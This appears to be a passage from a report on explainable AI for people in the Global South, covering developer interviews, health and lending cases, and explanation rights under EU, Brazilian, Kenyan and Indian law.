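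Unlike the jaundice app, this arrangement let the women ask questions, hear the answers in a familiar language and learn that the software might be wrong. It also let a midwife notice and correct a misunderstanding. Effoduh reports that the explainers improved comprehension and trust, but gives no measurements and no comparison with women who received the results alone. Because the software did not give its reasons, the midwives probably had to supply some from their own medical knowledge. A midwife's explanation could be medically sound and still differ from what had led the software to its result.

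Effoduh compares these staff to griots, the West African storytellers and musicians who preserve and interpret their communities' history, and suggests creating similar roles for explaining AI. The article also mentions researchers in Cape Town who are developing explanations that use simple pictures and storytelling for people with different levels of literacy. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) calls for AI diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa to explain each result to patients plainly in their own language. These three ideas are proposals or work in progress, whereas the Tanzanian explainers were in use. But people did all the explaining in Tanzania, so that example does not show whether recorded speech or automatic translation would work as well.

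## Why these users are left out, and what would serve them

The health workers in Uttar Pradesh saw explanations because researchers had come to study them, but many people who use AI systems in the Global South probably get none. Okolo and Lin (2024), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, interviewed 12 people who build such systems and found that only three used XAI.

### Twelve developers and their reasons

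The 12 interviewees worked on "AI for social good", which covers problems such as crop disease, poaching and the distribution of aid. Nine came from Africa or Latin America and three from the United States, and ten worked at least partly in universities. The interviews took place by video in May and June 2023. *You can't build what you don't understand* (Okolo and Lin, 2024) presents the same interviews more briefly, so the two papers count as one study.

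Most of the developers had heard of XAI, and all thought it would help their work. Some said they used it but could not name a method, even after the interviewers repeated their definition, and Okolo and Lin counted them as non-users. Seven of the nine non-users gave specific reasons for not using XAI, and some gave more than one.

| Reason for not using XAI | Developers |
|---|---|
| It takes extra specialist knowledge | 3 |
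| The project had little need for it | 2 |
| It takes too much computing power | 2 |
| It takes effort to add to existing work | 1 |
| The project's constraints ruled it out | 1 |
| The methods do not scale | 1 |

Shortages of computing power and specialists probably affect poorly funded teams most, but busy developers anywhere might give the other reasons. The study had no comparison group in richer countries, so it cannot show that developers in the Global South use XAI less.

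One of the three users found that LIME and SHAP did not suit his project on gender bias in translations of Ugandan languages. The methods missed too much of the languages' nuance to show him whether a translation was right. This is partly a limit of feature attribution itself, which can show which words influenced a translation but not whether it is correct.

Some of the developers distinguished direct from indirect end users. In an aid programme, the direct users are the officials who decide whom to help, and the indirect users are the people who receive aid or go without. One developer considered her explanations effective because policymakers got a general sense of the algorithm and felt comfortable with it. She did not expect them to understand how it decided individual cases, which is what a family refused aid would need to know.

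Two developers doubted that explanations would help their end users, who they said had little AI literacy. These users were policymakers and bankers, so the doubts extended beyond people with little schooling. Other developers disagreed. One said people who do not understand a system will not use it correctly, and another said explanations help users dispute the model and contribute their own expertise.

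Eight of the 12 developers consulted users or partner organisations when choosing a problem to work on. They held online meetings, interviews and workshops, and two answered questions on WhatsApp. Most mentioned no particular method, and one said, "I kinda just try my best." She translated XAI outputs into everyday speech for the organisations she worked with. Several thought users needed to understand the data more than the model, which fits the case of the Kenyan herders whose cattle did not match the software's template.

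These conversations were mostly with direct users. Several developers said indirect users were hard to involve, and one blamed low levels of education and digital literacy. If that is typical, developers are least likely to consult the people who most need a different kind of explanation.

Okolo and Lin also blame academic incentives. They write that many of the developers who used XAI did so mainly to help publish their papers. But only three of the developers had used XAI, and the detailed results attribute this view to just one of them. The incentive is plausible, since ten of the 12 interviewees worked in universities, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. The interviews also include only developers' opinions of what end users can understand.

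### From a narrow sample to a wrong decision

Unrepresentative studies may eventually harm people elsewhere. Researchers might test an explanation format on one population, programmers might build it into a toolkit, and developers in another country might give it to people who misread it. The evidence for some of these steps is much stronger than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers test explanations mostly on people in WEIRD countries | Direct, from reviews of user studies, although many studies give no country |
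| The results determine which formats toolkits include | None found; inferred |
| Toolkits spread some formats widely | Direct, from download counts |
| Developers use the same formats in the Global South | Direct but limited, from a small literature and a few interviews |
| Local users misread them | Direct for 35 Indian health workers using a mock app |
| The misreading leads to a wrong treatment or a lost loan | None found; inferred |

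SHAP's popularity is doubtful evidence that lay users understand it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP's software package had 193 million downloads by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a package that generates counterfactuals. Automated systems account for some downloads, so the figures don't show how many people use each package. Developers may also choose SHAP because it works with any model and has attractive mathematical properties.

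The problem may therefore start with a lack of testing on lay people anywhere, as well as with testing on the wrong people. If so, adding Kenyan participants to user studies would achieve little unless toolkit developers acted on the results. The interviews also suggest that users can be harmed when developers provide no explanation at all, because users then cannot tell when to doubt the system.

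The closest evidence for the last step comes from experiments on decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. The study shows that explanations can fail to protect patients from a faulty model, but it does not show that clinicians made errors because they misread the explanations. To test that, researchers could randomly assign explanation formats to clinics and compare how often staff refer the right patients.

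### What the law entitles people to

People who receive no explanation, or one they cannot follow, may have a legal right to something better. A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract clarified that right in the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that an Austrian phone operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. The information she did receive described her credit standing as very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

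The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough.

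The ruling also requires a company that considers some of the information a trade secret to give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. However, the right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose loan officer considers a score along with other evidence before deciding.

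Article 86 of the EU AI Act can cover that applicant. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful. That person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Euronews (2025) lists assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses.

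It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as lending. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the news site ComplexDiscovery reports that the original date of 2 August 2026 still stands for obligations the amendments did not substantially move. This suggests that Article 86 already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules defining a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

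Brazil's 2018 data protection law, Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act and India's 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act differ in what people can find out and what they can do next.

| Law | Information available | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | How an automated system used the person's data to reach the result | Human intervention and a right to contest the decision |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in Article 86 itself |
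| Brazil | The criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, subject to trade secrets | A review, not necessarily by a person |
| Kenya | Notice of the decision and, under 2021 regulations, meaningful information about the logic | Reconsideration, or a new decision that is not solely automated |
| India | A summary of the personal data and how the organisation processes it | Correction of the data and a complaints process |

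Brazil's law originally required a person to carry out the review, but an amendment removed this requirement, so a lender could use another automated system. In India, a borrower may be able to have a wrong debt figure corrected, but the Act does not require the lender to say that debt was the reason for the refusal, so she would have to guess which figure to check.

None of these laws guarantees people an explanation in a form they can use. The GDPR allows organisations to give information orally if the person asks. The Indian law requires organisations to offer consent notices in English and 22 other languages. This could help a Marathi speaker who can read, but the notices cover what an organisation wants to do with personal data, not why it turned someone down.

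### The "average" customer

A legal duty to be intelligible raises the question of who must be able to understand. EU consumer law often assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. To examine how this idea works for AI explanations, State and colleagues showed several explanations to GDPR specialists. They contacted about 30 experts, of whom nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews.

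The experts imagined they were advising a bank whose model, trained on German credit data, had refused a loan. Each saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals and a pair of rules. The researchers presented one correct refusal and one mistaken one, but the experts' answers differed little between the two.

The experts generally found the explanations difficult and incomplete. One complained that they were unclear even to someone "who has read a paper or two". Another doubted that an average user exists, and a third suggested separate benchmarks for an average person and an average lawyer.

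The study did not test any bank customers, so the experts could only estimate what customers would understand. But if specialists in this area of law struggle with an explanation, a bank has little reason to assume its customers will understand it.

The experts' views on counterfactuals also complicate the Court's suggestion. A small majority thought counterfactuals could help a customer contest a decision, but considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said counterfactuals would make customers happy by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but did not help in assessing discrimination. Only six experts evaluated this format, so the majority is weak evidence, but the objection holds regardless, because a counterfactual can tell an applicant how to satisfy a rule without revealing whether the rule is fair.

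An explanation that suits the average user can also fail the users furthest from that average. If 90 of a bank's 100 customers read well and ten cannot read, a written explanation could work for most customers but be useless to those ten. The bank could avoid this by testing its explanations separately with the customers most likely to have difficulty. State and colleagues recommend plain text alongside charts, optional layers of detail, translations and audio, but they did not test these changes.

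### Adapted explanations or trusted experts

Translation and audio are useful only if people need an explanation. In *Applying a Principle of Explicability to AI Research in Africa* (2021), Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman asked whether researchers there should adopt the principle of explicability, which combines making a system understandable with making someone accountable for it. They were concerned about treating values from elsewhere as universal, especially since outsiders have historically imposed their values on Africa. They concluded that the principle can support African interests and values and help solve technical problems in machine learning.

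*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* proposes local requirements for AI systems that diagnose or prioritise patients without a mandatory human check. Health services should tell patients, in plain language, that a computer analysed their data. Patients or clinicians should be able to have a person review the result before anyone acts on it. Explanations should give clinicians technical evidence and patients a simple account in their local language. The paper suggests that hospitals write these requirements into purchase contracts without waiting for new laws, since no African country had implemented formal AI regulation as of 2024.

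The paper's examples are tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, screening for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease in Zambia, and health chatbots in Ghana. It says that patients had no formal way to learn about the AI, question its results or request a human check, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. In the Zambian case, the claim rests largely on studies and documents that do not discuss what patients were told, and a nurse may have explained the system without anyone recording it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems, and it presents its three principles as hypotheses.

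*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* proposes relying less on explanations and having qualified experts test and certify AI outputs, so that everyone else can depend on experts they already trust. Patients already take medicines this way, without knowing how the medicines work. The paper also suggests that people can come to trust a system through practical experience with it.

The paper supports this with a logical argument against explaining a complicated model through a simpler one. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable and the simpler one was unnecessary. If it does not, explaining the difference requires another model, and so on indefinitely. But this assumes that an explanation must be complete to be useful. A map leaves out most of a city and still helps people find the station. The argument also does not apply to a counterfactual checked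 by running the original model with different inputs, because no second model is involved.

The two proposals overlap more than the phrase "post-XAI" suggests. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* still calls for communication suited to the user's age, expertise and culture, delivered through professionals. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* calls for human review as well as explanations. They differ mainly on whether a patient needs to know the reasons for a result, or only that a competent person has checked it. That may depend on what the patient can do with the reasons.

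### A patient who cannot read the screen

A woman in rural Tanzania who speaks Swahili and cannot read might have her chest X-ray checked for tuberculosis by software that finds no sign of it. A heatmap or written summary would not help her, but a nurse or a recording could tell her the result in Swahili.

She still could not judge whether the software had read the X-ray correctly. The most useful information for her is that a computer made the assessment, that it sometimes misses the disease, and that she should return if her symptoms continue. Telling her this doesn't require SHAP or any other method of explaining an individual output, but someone does need to know how often the software is wrong among people like her.

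Expert testing can provide that information. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* cites an early evaluation in Tanzania, in which the software scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that 84% of the time, the software would rate a person with tuberculosis as more likely to have the disease than a person without it. Such testing protects patients whether or not they can read, but it cannot identify which individual results are wrong.

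A right to human review could catch some of those errors, but clinics use this software because they have too few people who can read X-rays. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have tuberculosis. The software flags 40 of the 50 and clears 760 of the other 950, so it clears 770 people in total, ten of whom are ill. Those ten have little reason to request a review, because the result was reassuring. To find them all, a specialist might have to check all 770 X-rays.

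A trusted local health worker could pass on the result and notice symptoms that do not fit it. But the health workers who tried the jaundice app were also trusted, and they misread its explanations and doubted their own knowledge. The Tanzanian midwives who explained ultrasound results asked the developers for training. The health worker therefore needs an explanation, even if the patient does not, and somewhere to send the patient when the software seems wrong.

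Practical experience would help the health worker more than the patient, who has only one X-ray. A health worker who sees hundreds of results, and later finds out which were right, can learn when to doubt the software.

### A borrower with no appeal

A market trader in India might apply for a loan, be rejected by an automated system and have no way to appeal. A voice message in her own language could tell her that debt was the main reason and how much lower it needed to be for approval. She could then pay some of it off, apply again or try another lender. The explanation would be useful even without an appeal, provided the lender keeps the same model and she can afford to reduce her debt.

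An explanation helps a loan applicant much less if the lender has made a mistake. She might learn that the model counted a loan she had already repaid, yet have no way to get the decision changed. She could ask the lender to correct her record, but the lender would not have to reconsider its decision.

In *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI*, Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues (2022) argue that weak institutions make explanations more important. India had no general data protection law at the time. They proposed designing explanations with marginalised communities, including people in rural India who cannot read, and planned to use bank loans as one example. Such explanations could help borrowers notice unfair treatment and complain together, but someone must still have the power to act on the complaint.

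Trusted experts are also a weaker substitute in lending than in medicine, because a doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, whereas a loan officer works for the lender. An expert might certify that the model predicts repayment well overall, but this would not reveal an error in one trader's record. An independent adviser, such as a consumer organisation, could look for such an error but would need to know which data the lender used. The EU's approach to trade secrets offers a partial model, since a regulator or court can examine information that the applicant may not see.

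She could learn by applying repeatedly with different loan amounts to see what the lender accepts, but she might lose income while waiting, and the model could change in the meantime.

Okolo and Lin recommend models that people can understand directly. One of their interviewees sometimes used a simple statistical model with only 20 features. If a lender published such a model as a points table, an adviser could recalculate the trader's score with her and spot the repaid loan. The lender might object that applicants would game the system, and the trader would still need someone to read the table to her.

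Okolo and Lin also suggest asking communities, before a system goes into use, which outcomes they would consider fair and how the system should explain its decisions. They base the idea on a public consultation in which 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an AI company's language model. In lending, people consulted this way might say that membership of an informal savings group should count in an applicant's favour. Nobody in their study had tried this, and a lender could ignore the answers. Consultation could prevent some bad refusals, but a trader whose record is wrong would still need someone with a duty to correct it and decide her application again.
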